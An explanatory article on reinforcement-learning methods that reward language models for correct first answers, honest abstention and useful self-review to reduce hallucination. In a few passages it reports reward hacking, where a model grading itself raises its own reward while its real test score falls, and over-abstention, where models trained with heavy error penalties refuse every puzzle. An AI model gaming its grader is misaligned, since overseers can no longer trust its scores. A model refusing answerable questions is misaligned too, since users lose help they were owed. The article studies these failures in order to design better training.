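# Rewarding a Correct First Answer and an Honest Review in Language Model Fine-Tuning

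## First answers, reviews, rewards and graders

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities that depend on the text so far. Its weights are the numbers that determine those probabilities. Pretraining sets the weights by training the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and fine-tuning then adjusts them for a narrower purpose. One way to fine-tune a model is to train it to imitate good examples. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own outputs, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

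Developers use this kind of training partly to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They can reward the model for answering correctly the first time, for reviewing its answer well afterwards, or for both.

### One question through one training step

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. The prompt asked for a day and month only if the model knew them. Over three attempts, the model output "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". Kalai's birthday is in autumn, so all three were hallucinations. The model could have abstained (declined to answer), for example by saying "I don't know".

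Suppose a developer puts the same question into a training set and stores the true date, called the reference answer, beside it. The model reads the question and outputs "03-07". This is its first answer, the one it gives before it is asked to review anything. A second prompt then gives the model the question and "03-07" and asks whether the answer is correct. The model's reply, that it is probably not correct, is a review. A review may also rate the first answer with a number, replace it, or report how the model got there.

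A grader compares "03-07" with the reference answer, finds that they don't match, and gives the first answer a reward of 0. The reward is the number that training pushes the model to increase. The grader also uses this comparison to score the review, which earns 1 because it correctly identified the first answer as wrong. The algorithm then changes the weights slightly. If other attempts at the same task score differently, this change makes "03-07" a little less likely as a reply to the question and the review a little more likely as a reply to "03-07".

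The model is not given the true date during this step. Training of this kind shifts probability among outputs the model already produces sometimes. If the correct date is never among them, no reward can teach it, and the best remaining result for that question is an abstention.

A self-correction is a review that turns a wrong first answer into a right one without outside information. The opposite is capitulation, in which the model gives up a correct first answer after a review or a challenge.

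### Why hidden reasoning is not a review

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they reply, and users often do not see it. In this reasoning, a model may propose a date, doubt it and settle on another. This resembles a review, but the model has not yet committed to an answer, so only the date in its reply counts as the first answer. When the grader scores only the reply, every token in the output gets the same credit, so a useful check in the reasoning gets no more than the idle remarks around it. A review comes after the model has committed to an answer, so a grader can score the first answer and the review separately and compare them.

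Checks inside the reasoning also change very little. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 outputs from each of eight reasoning models on mathematics problems and marked every point where the reasoning reached a candidate answer. More than 90% of the passages after a candidate left the answer unchanged, and in most cases less than 2% turned a wrong candidate into a right one. The text after the first candidate used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

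Kang and colleagues then fine-tuned two smaller models on worked solutions, cutting some solutions off at the first candidate answer and others at the sixth, with the same total number of tokens. The models that had seen more re-checking scored about 4 points higher, with 3.75 points coming from better first candidates and 0.3 from later corrections. The models were trained by imitation on mathematics, so the result may not carry over to training with rewards or to factual recall. Still, it is a reason for caution about claims that a model has learned to review, since training on reviews can raise final accuracy simply by improving first answers. An experiment has to measure the accuracy of both first and final answers to tell which happened.

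### Policy, reward and the penalty for drift

In reinforcement learning, the model in training is the policy: a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output for a given input. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, write the aim of training in a standard form. The policy should maximise the average, over questions *x* and outputs *y*, of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × KL(policy, starting model)

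Here *r* is the reward, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy of the model, usually the model before this training. The coefficient *β* sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without such a penalty, training can reduce fluency or general skill for a slightly higher reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it the most popular safeguard of its kind as of 2026.

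Suppose the starting model gave the right birthday 10% of the time and abstained otherwise, and training has raised the 10% to 40%. The divergence on this question is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9), or about 0.31. Chen and colleagues set *β* to 0.001 for the larger of their two models, which makes the penalty about 0.0003. The average reward, at 1 point per correct answer, has risen by 0.3. The penalty therefore has little effect on changes that earn reward and mainly limits changes that earn nothing. Chen and colleagues rely on it to preserve the correct answers that the model could already give while the reward reduces the wrong ones.

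### Scoring an answer against its group

The algorithm behind much of this research is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A reward of 0.5 means little by itself, since it may be a fine result on a hard question and a poor one on an easy question. The older standard method, PPO, trained a second network to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples several outputs for the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. Each output receives an advantage:

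advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If a first answer to the birthday question earns a reward of 1 for matching the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and one of five first answers matches, the rewards have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4.

| First answer | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "03-07" | 0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| "15-06" | 0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
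| "01-01" | 0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| the true date | 1 | 0.8 | 2 |

The algorithm raises the probability of every token in the fifth output, including any hidden reasoning that led to it, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other four. It also limits how much one update can change any probability. The abstention gets the same low score as the invented dates, so scoring for accuracy alone encourages a model to guess.

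If all five answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. The model therefore learns nothing from these errors. The same happens when all five answers are correct, but it does no harm in that case.

A reward that is nearly always 0 therefore wastes a lot of training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters in practice. They trained a small model (0.8 billion parameters) to answer questions using a Wikipedia search, with answers in groups of five, and varied only the reward. One version rewarded only an exact match with the reference answer, while the other two gave partial credit for overlapping words. At equal training length, the exact-match reward did worst with every random seed, even when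 the test was also exact match. That fits the arithmetic above, though it does not prove that equal scores within groups were the cause. Jayadas and colleagues also cite a study of larger models in which partial credit did worse because the policy stopped giving final answers.

### Three sources of reward

*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, lists many sources of reward, including human ratings, fixed rules, knowledge bases, software tools and other language models. Three sources matter most for factual answers.

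The simplest grader checks a reply against a reference answer, but the score depends on how the two are compared. The grading instructions in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of short factual questions, include an example about the names of Barack Obama's children, with "Malia Obama and Sasha Obama" as the reference answer. An exact-match rule gives the reply "sasha and malia obama" 0, because the words are in a different order. The word-overlap score that Jayadas and colleagues used would give it about 0.89, since all four of its words occur in the reference answer and cover four of the five words there. The SimpleQA Verified instructions count it as correct. They are written for a language model grader, which can identify that the two phrases name the same people. They also count a reply as not attempted if it hedges by offering several candidates without settling on one.

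A model grader is a language model whose judgement of an output sets the reward. Grading is easy when the model is given a reference answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the original SimpleQA test, mentions an informal check in which people read 300 graded answers and disagreed with the grader on two.

A developer without a reference answer can check the output against retrieved evidence. Chen and colleagues collected up to ten web pages for each training prompt in advance. For each output, a search program picks the eight most relevant passages, and a model grader checks whether the output contradicts them. The reward is 1 if the grader finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise. This works for long answers that no single reference could cover. But if none of the retrieved pages gives Kalai's birthday, the answer "03-07" contradicts nothing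 and earns full reward. "I don't know" also earns full reward, which is one reason the method can teach abstention.

The third source is a model grader's opinion, given without a reference answer or documents. For comparison, Chen and colleagues include a language model that rates the overall quality of each output from 0 to 10. This takes few resources and works for any question. But a grader that has not learned the birthday can only judge whether "03-07" looks like a good answer, and a confident invention may look better than an honest abstention. All three sources can involve a language model, but they differ in practice in how much information the grader has besides its own memory.

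### Paying for both

The proposal is to pay for a correct first answer and also for a good review. In its simplest form the total reward is

*R* = *R*₁ + *λR*₂

where *R*₁ scores the first answer, *R*₂ scores the review and *λ* sets how much the review counts.

Researchers have already trained models with rewards for both solving problems and checking the solutions, mostly in mathematics. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) uses separate exercises for the two tasks. The model earns reward for solving a problem if its result matches the reference answer, and for checking one of its own solutions if it correctly judges whether the solution is right. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) has the model solve each problem and check its own response in the same round of training, with a fixed rule determining the reward for both. According to *FABSVer* (2026), joint training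 on solving and verifying is now the typical approach. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* describes a related method in which the model gives a confidence estimate with its answer and loses reward when its confidence doesn't match whether the answer is correct. This is meant to improve calibration, which is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

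*Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026) applies the idea directly to hallucination. A model answers a question about an image, receives a diagnosis of its response and then revises it. The reward has five parts: the accuracy of the final answer, whether that answer is free of hallucination, the improvement over the first response, correct formatting, and a safety term that drops when a revision makes a reliable first answer worse.

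These designs differ in which tokens get the credit, and I would expect that to matter a good deal.

When solving and reviewing are separate exercises, the reward for a review directly credits only the review's tokens. But both exercises update the same weights, so practice at reviewing can also change the first answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* found that it improved them. The remote-sensing design scores the whole sequence at once, so the revision also affects the credit given to the first answer's tokens. Training can then favour first answers that make a good revision easy, whether or not they are good answers.

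Reviewing an answer is also easier in mathematics than in factual recall. A model can check a sum by redoing it, but it can check a birthday only with the same weights that produced the date. Repeated attempts may still help, since three different dates from three attempts suggest that the model does not know the answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, used this kind of consistency check without any training. They had four leading models answer each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, judge whether the two answers agreed, and abstain if they did not. Every model gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones.

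Whether rewarding both the first answer and the review reduces hallucination depends first on what behaviour each reward favours. Suppose *λ* is 1 and the review says only whether the first answer is correct. The model earns 2 if it endorses a correct answer and 0 if it endorses a wrong one. It earns 1 for retracting either, although a user would much prefer an honest retraction of a wrong answer to a needless retraction of a correct one. Other ways of rewarding the review, such as the extra reward for improvement in the training method SCoRe, create different incentives.

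A grader can be wrong, and training reinforces whatever it rewards, including behavior it rewards by mistake. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward without doing what the developer meant to measure. The risk is clearest when one model both answers and grades. In an experiment in *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), such a model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 training steps while the reward it gave itself rose.

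## Scoring the first answer as right, wrong or "I don't know"

A reward of 1 for a right first answer and 0 for anything else favours guessing, however unsure the model is. In the earlier birthday example, a model with probability *p* of giving the right date earns *p* on average by answering and 0 by abstaining. Even a date picked at random, which is right about once in 365 times, earns about 0.003 on average. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that when a grader gives only 1 or 0, and 0 to every abstention, no set of beliefs about the correct answer makes abstaining the best response.

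### The penalty that sets a threshold

The remedy is to charge for errors. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, answering earns on average

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). A developer who wants answers only above some confidence *t* can set *t* equal to that fraction and solve for the penalty:

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

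| Threshold *t* | Penalty *L* | Average reward for answering at *p* = 0.6 | at *p* = 0.8 | at *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for an error is 3, which cancels three right answers, so a model that is right three times in four breaks even. The September 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives the penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at 2/3, but the version *Nature* published in April 2026 gives it as 3.

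Only the spacing of the three scores matters:

*t* = (abstention score − wrong score) / (right score − wrong score)

Scores of 1 for a right answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for an error therefore create the same incentive as 1, 0 and −3. Under GRPO they also produce identical advantages, because its formula cancels any shift or change of scale in the scores. A method called KnowRL scores the same three outcomes +2, +1 and −1, which sets its threshold for answering at a 2/3 chance of being right.

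### Why pretrained models guess

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, begin their argument with pretraining, before the model receives any reward. They ask whether a model pretrained on text with no false statements would still produce false statements.

Their proof turns the model into a classifier. Take all the plausible statements a model could produce, some valid and some false, and label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of false statements. If this classifier often mislabels statements, the model must also generate false ones:

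error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements / false statements) − calibration gap

The classifier is tested on an even mix of valid and false statements. The calibration gap is the difference between the probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and the probability the training text gives them. Ordinary pretraining keeps this gap small, because if it were large, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would fit the text better.

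Birthdays are hard for any such classifier because no pattern links a name to a date. For these, the proof gives a more specific result using an estimate by Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, roughly 20% of future birthday questions will concern people the text never mentioned. A model trained to continue text as people write it will give a date about as often as they do, and for an unseen person 364 of the 365 dates are wrong. With 100 million training examples, the other terms in the theorem lower the 20% figure by only about 2 percentage points, so a calibrated model would hallucinate on at least 18% of such questions. By contrast, country capitals appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

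Models have often invented references to books and articles, which does not fit this pattern because most publications are mentioned repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a poor internal representation, just as a model that reads text in multi-letter tokens has trouble counting letters.

The theorem applies to pretrained models, and later training can break the calibration it relies on. The preprint's example of a model that never hallucinates combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and abstains on everything else. By contrast, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that some baseline rate of hallucination is guaranteed and that bad incentives amplify it. The database example shows that avoiding hallucination is possible in principle, but not whether a model could answer a wide range of questions without ever making an error.

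### Why tests preserve the guessing, and what open rubrics would change

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist, even if later training could remove most of them, because of the tests developers use to choose between models. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

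Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA illustrate the effect:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it scores lower, at −56.2 points per 100 questions against −4.8. Both models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

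Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. A prompt might tell the model that it loses 3 points for an error and should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. Another might set no penalty and ask for a best guess. One model can then do well under every rule, whereas a hidden penalty forces developers to pick one level of caution for all uses. When the prompt asked for best guesses, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

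Kalai and colleagues also tested whether open rubrics would favour a technique that reduces hallucination. They used the consistency check described earlier, in which a model abstains if its two answers disagree. The check lowered GPT-5's ordinary accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30, and it improved all four models' scores at every penalty. The result at zero penalty is weaker evidence because the model there picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

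Stating the penalty in the prompt also helped. At a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they were still answering too often.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded even less to stated penalties. They gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with penalties of up to 100 for an error. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong. The two experiments used different models, questions and wording, any of which could explain the difference in results. Both show that a warning in the prompt does not make a model cautious enough when errors are heavily penalized.

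In the Live Science essay *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing, an assistant professor, objected on commercial grounds that users want confident answers, that they would have a worse experience with a model that often admitted uncertainty, and that working out when to abstain takes extra computation. Open rubrics answer part of this objection, since a user or developer can still ask for a best guess. Kalai and colleagues concede, though, that real users rarely state how confident they want a model to be. A test without a stated rule is therefore closer to ordinary use, and a developer still has to choose a default level of confidence.

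Kalai and colleagues argue that models hallucinate because they lack the fact and because the scoring rewards them for answering anyway. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that their analysis does not separate these two causes empirically. Doing so would require training the same model on the same questions and changing only the score for abstaining.

### One group of eight under two rewards

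*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026; first posted in September 2025) makes a similar comparison, training models with GRPO under two rewards. The two-valued reward gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, including an abstention. The three-valued reward gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so its threshold is 0.5.

Suppose the model answers a question eight times, with two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. The two-valued rewards have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. The three-valued rewards have a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.83.

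| First answer | Count | Two-valued reward | Advantage | Three-valued reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | +1 | 1.73 | +1 | 1.51 |
| Abstention | 2 | −1 | −0.58 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Wrong | 4 | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

The two-valued reward discourages abstentions and errors equally. The three-valued reward encourages abstentions, though less than right answers, and discourages errors more strongly.

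With the three-valued reward, training makes abstention more likely whenever the group's mean reward is negative, that is, when wrong answers outnumber right ones. If the group had contained four right answers and two wrong ones, training would have made abstention less likely. For a general penalty *L*, abstention becomes more likely when the share of right answers among the attempts is below *L*/(1 + *L*). This is the threshold derived above, with the model's actual success rate on the question in place of its confidence.

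*TIAR* (2026) objects that TruthRL fixes this threshold at 0.5 however difficult the questions are, and proposes a reward for abstention that varies with the model's success rate. But a fixed threshold already accounts for difficulty, because it is compared with a success rate that differs from question to question. The threshold reflects how much an error matters, so a good reason to change it would be that errors matter more in one use than in another.

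Groups with no abstentions are a bigger problem, because the size of the penalty then has no effect. If two of the eight outputs are right and six are wrong, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58 whether the penalty for an error is 1 or 9. A model that never abstains therefore cannot learn to do so through the penalty alone. *TruthRL* addresses this by stating in the prompt that the model may answer "I don't know".

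The opposite problem occurs when a group contains only errors and abstentions. The two-valued reward gives every output the same score, so the model learns nothing from the group, while the three-valued reward strongly favours abstaining. That is usually what the developer wants, but *KARL* (2026) reports that early in training, such groups dominate what the model learns about abstaining. They can lead a model into what the paper calls an "abstention trap", where it starts abstaining on questions before it has learned to answer them.

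### What TruthRL found

Wei and colleagues trained two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on questions from the CRAG benchmark. They tested the models on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The questions in HotpotQA and MuSiQue require several steps. The models answered both from memory and with retrieved documents, and a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, graded the answers against reference answers.

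The comparison methods included plain prompting and supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the reference answers. R-Tuning also uses imitation, but first samples 256 answers to each training question and replaces the reference answer with "I don't know" if all 256 are wrong. RLKF is an earlier reinforcement learning method for teaching refusal. These are the averages across the four tests for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents, with abstentions calculated as the remainder:

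| Method | Wrong | Right | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 54.1% | 37.7% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 58.9% | 41.1% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 48.8% | 40.1% | 11.1% |
| RLKF | 35.4% | 37.0% | 27.6% |
| Two-valued reward | 47.7% | 52.2% | 0.1% |
| Three-valued reward | 18.8% | 44.4% | 36.8% |

The last two rows are the most informative because those models differ only in the reward for abstaining. The three-valued reward produced about 37 more abstentions per 100 questions. On net, 29 of these replaced errors and 8 replaced right answers. So the model trained with the two-valued reward would have been right on roughly a fifth of those questions, well below the 50% needed to make answering worthwhile. This is good evidence that incentives cause a large share of wrong answers, at least in small models.

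The penalty itself added no knowledge. With retrieved documents, accuracy on CRAG rose from 48.8% under prompting to 56.6% under the three-valued reward, while hallucinations fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. But the two-valued reward raised accuracy further, to 60.3%, so the gain came from reinforcement learning in general, perhaps through better use of the documents. When the models answered from memory, average accuracy was lower under the three-valued reward than under prompting, falling from 32.1% to 31.0% for Llama and from 22.7% to 18.6% for Qwen.

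Wei and colleagues also looked at difficult CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly. The model trained with the three-valued reward abstained on 84.5% of these and hallucinated on the rest, while the two-valued version hallucinated on nearly all of them. The tendency to abstain carried over to GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, without making the model refuse too often. Errors fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, and accuracy rose slightly. R-Tuning did much worse there, abstaining on 91.3% of the problems.

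Several additions to the reward did not improve results. One version gave +1 for abstaining on questions that the model had failed in all 256 earlier samples. Training with it produced an average score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 23.2 points, compared with 25.6 for the simple reward. Wei and colleagues suggest that the samples went out of date as training changed what the model could answer. Extra rewards for good reasoning did not help either.

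They also varied the reward for abstaining on CRAG. By the formula above, each value corresponds to a different threshold:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Wrong | Right | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 26.9% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 19.4% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 15.8% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward for abstaining gives the best balance. But their measure, right answers minus wrong answers, also counts an abstention as 0, so it favours the model trained on that scale. If an abstention is worth half a point, the model trained with +0.5 scores higher, with 51.6 points against 49.2. The result supports matching the training reward to how serious errors are in use, but it does not show that 0 is the right value. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer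 In Large Language Models* (2026) leaves the value for the developer to choose.

The grader mattered more than any of these changes. When Wei and colleagues replaced the model grader with a simple rule, hallucinations fell to 3.6%, but right answers fell to about zero because the model abstained on nearly everything. It probably did so because the rule rejected right answers in unexpected wording. If a grader accepts only a share *a* of right answers, and the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when *a* × *p* exceeds the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, a grader that rejects half of all right answers gives even a model that is always right no incentive to answer. Model graders reject fewer right answers over wording but make other errors.

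### How many right answers an avoided error costs

Mohamadi and colleagues measured the trade-off by training separate Qwen3.5-4B models on difficult problems from the MATH benchmark, with penalties from 0 to 10. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25%, with about one fewer right answer per 100 problems. Raising it from 1 to 10 reduced wrong answers to 2.75%, but abstentions reached 34% and the model gave about 25 fewer right answers per 100 problems, or roughly seven fewer for each error it avoided. That trade is worthwhile under a penalty of 10, which treats one error as being as bad as losing ten right answers, but many users would not accept it.

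Too large a penalty can also make training fail. On logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth, penalties from 1 to 5 reduced a smaller model's errors from about 15% to under 2%. The model abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 10, abstentions on easy puzzles jumped to 97% early in training before falling back to about 10%. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

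The model trained with an error penalty of 20 could have earned more reward by answering some puzzles than by refusing them all. When Mohamadi and colleagues used that same penalty to score the model trained with a penalty of 10, it averaged 0.559 per puzzle, whereas refusing every puzzle scores 0. The way GRPO calculates updates may explain why the model trained at 20 got stuck. Once all the outputs in a group are abstentions, their rewards are equal, and nothing pushes the model back towards answering.

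Training a single model to adjust to a stated penalty, as open rubrics require, is harder than training a separate model for each penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on MATH by varying the penalty during training and including it in the prompt. As the stated penalty increased, the model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models.

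### Whether the model can tell when it is likely to be wrong

During training, a grader marks which answers are wrong. On a new question, the model has to estimate from the question and its own processing whether it is likely to fail. If neither differs between the answers it gets right and those it gets wrong, a penalty can change how often the model answers overall but can't teach it to abstain selectively.

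Models do have some signal of this kind. Wei and colleagues found that, before Llama was trained with this reward, taking a majority vote over more of its answers reduced hallucinations and increased abstentions. Confident errors are harder to correct. If a model answers "03-07" on all eight attempts, every attempt earns the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the group. The reward works best on questions where the model's answers already vary.

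In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result than *TruthRL*. They trained Qwen3-14B with four variants of a threshold-based reward, using three random seeds for each, and tested it at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which were not used in training. Before training, the model answered 79.4% of TriviaQA questions and got 42.9% of those answers wrong. The best variant answered 27.6% and got 22.1% of them wrong. Its average score was 0.009, barely above the 0 a model gets by always abstaining. On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, every variant scored below 0. Which variants did better depended on the seed.

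These runs used only 504 training questions and updated only a limited set of added weights, so they do not refute *TruthRL*. The exact-match grader was also too strict. A human review of 150 selected responses found 40 correct ones that it had marked wrong.

Terven and colleagues got a better result without changing the answering model. They trained a separate set of weights to read a question and a proposed answer and estimate the probability that the answer was right. The system then showed the answer only if this estimate exceeded the threshold. On TriviaQA it answered 30.9% of questions, got 14.5% of those answers wrong and scored 0.042. On NQ-Open it too scored worse than always abstaining. In effect, this selector reviews a finished first answer. On TriviaQA it separated right answers from wrong ones better than the original model did when asked to judge the same answers.

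## Training a second attempt with SCoRe

A selector like the one Terven and colleagues trained can withhold a doubtful answer but can't supply a better one. The simplest way to get a better one is to ask the model to check its work and answer again, but without special training this often lowers accuracy. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark on its first attempt. When told that its solution might contain an error and asked to correct it if so, the model got only 41.4% right on its second attempt.

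These figures come from *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), first posted in September 2024. It introduced SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), one of the first methods to make a model's second answer clearly better than its first without outside help.

### When an untrained review helps

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported that models struggle to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes get worse. Earlier papers had reported gains. Kumar and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in set-up. Some of the earlier experiments used the true answers during correction, and others used weak prompts for the first answer, which left easy errors to fix.

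Whether a review helps also depends on how good the first answers are. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

change = (1 − *A*) × recovery rate − *A* × harm rate

The recovery rate is the share of wrong first answers that the model corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right first answers that it changes to wrong ones. If *A* is the accuracy of the first answers, the second attempt raises accuracy only if the recovery rate divided by the harm rate exceeds *A*/(1 − *A*). A model that is right half the time therefore needs a recovery rate above its harm rate, while a model that is right 90% of the time needs a recovery rate more than nine times its harm rate.

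A fairly careful reviewer can still lower its accuracy, as Llama 3.1 70B did on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Its first answers were right 89% of the time. On review, it fixed 35% of its errors and changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. The first rate was 6.4 times the second, but it had to be 8.4 times as high to break even, so accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

Zhang tested 29 open-weight models in this way. Review lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on the school mathematics test GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning. Five review prompts all lowered average accuracy on BoolQ, the neutral one least. Prompts that pushed harder for a change added more newly wrong answers than newly correct ones.

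Some of the study's large gains warrant caution. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, but *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reports 86.2% for the same model on the same test with no review. The second attempt probably made up for a poor set-up in the first, the problem Kumar and colleagues identified in older work.

Review is more reliable when answers are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models SAT problems, which ask for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding these values can be very hard, but checking them is simple. Review removed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from correct to incorrect.

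The results were less impressive on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which test expert knowledge and reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers and changed 9.3% from right to wrong, for a net gain of 1.2 points. Two weaker models gained 6.5 and 7 points, but they started below 17% accuracy, so they had few right answers to lose. This is probably the test in the study closest to factual recall.

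### Why imitating corrections does not teach correction

Kumar and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer MATH problems twice and built two kinds of training set from the results. A method called STaR kept only cases where the model turned a wrong answer into a right one. Pair-SFT matched wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. A variant of each added cases where both answers were right, to show the model when to leave an answer alone.

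| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with both-right cases | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with both-right cases | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns give shares of all problems. None of the four methods raised accuracy on review by more than 1.8 points, and the best one improved mainly by changing fewer correct answers to incorrect ones.

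One reason is distribution shift, a mismatch between the training examples and what the model encounters in use. The examples contain mistakes the model made before training. Training changes the weights, so the model starts to make different mistakes, and learning to correct the old ones does not teach it to correct the new ones. During Pair-SFT, the model got better at correcting stored first answers, even on problems outside the training set, but it got worse at correcting its own new ones.

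A programming test showed the same mismatch. After Pair-SFT, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8% of a set of faulty programs written by another model, up from 47.3%. When it reviewed its own programs, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. Testing only on other models' errors would have missed this decline.

The other reason is behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to repeat its first answer instead of reviewing it. Kumar and colleagues measured how much text changed between the two answers and found that the fine-tuned models often changed nothing. The last row of the table shows the extreme case, in which the model neither fixed nor broke any answers.

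### Why rewarding the second answer is not enough

Because the model practises on first answers it has just produced, reinforcement learning removes the distribution shift, but it does not prevent the collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded the model only for a correct second answer, both answers improved but the gap between them did not grow. The model soon stopped proposing different answers on review.

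The reward gives the model little reason to do more than repeat its first answer. On a training problem, the model can learn to find the solution immediately and repeat it, or to make a mistake and fix it. The second answer earns 1 either way. If the first answer also earns a reward, solving and repeating earns 2 in total, while correcting a mistake earns only 1. But on new problems, some first answers will be wrong, and a model in the habit of repeating its answers will leave them wrong.

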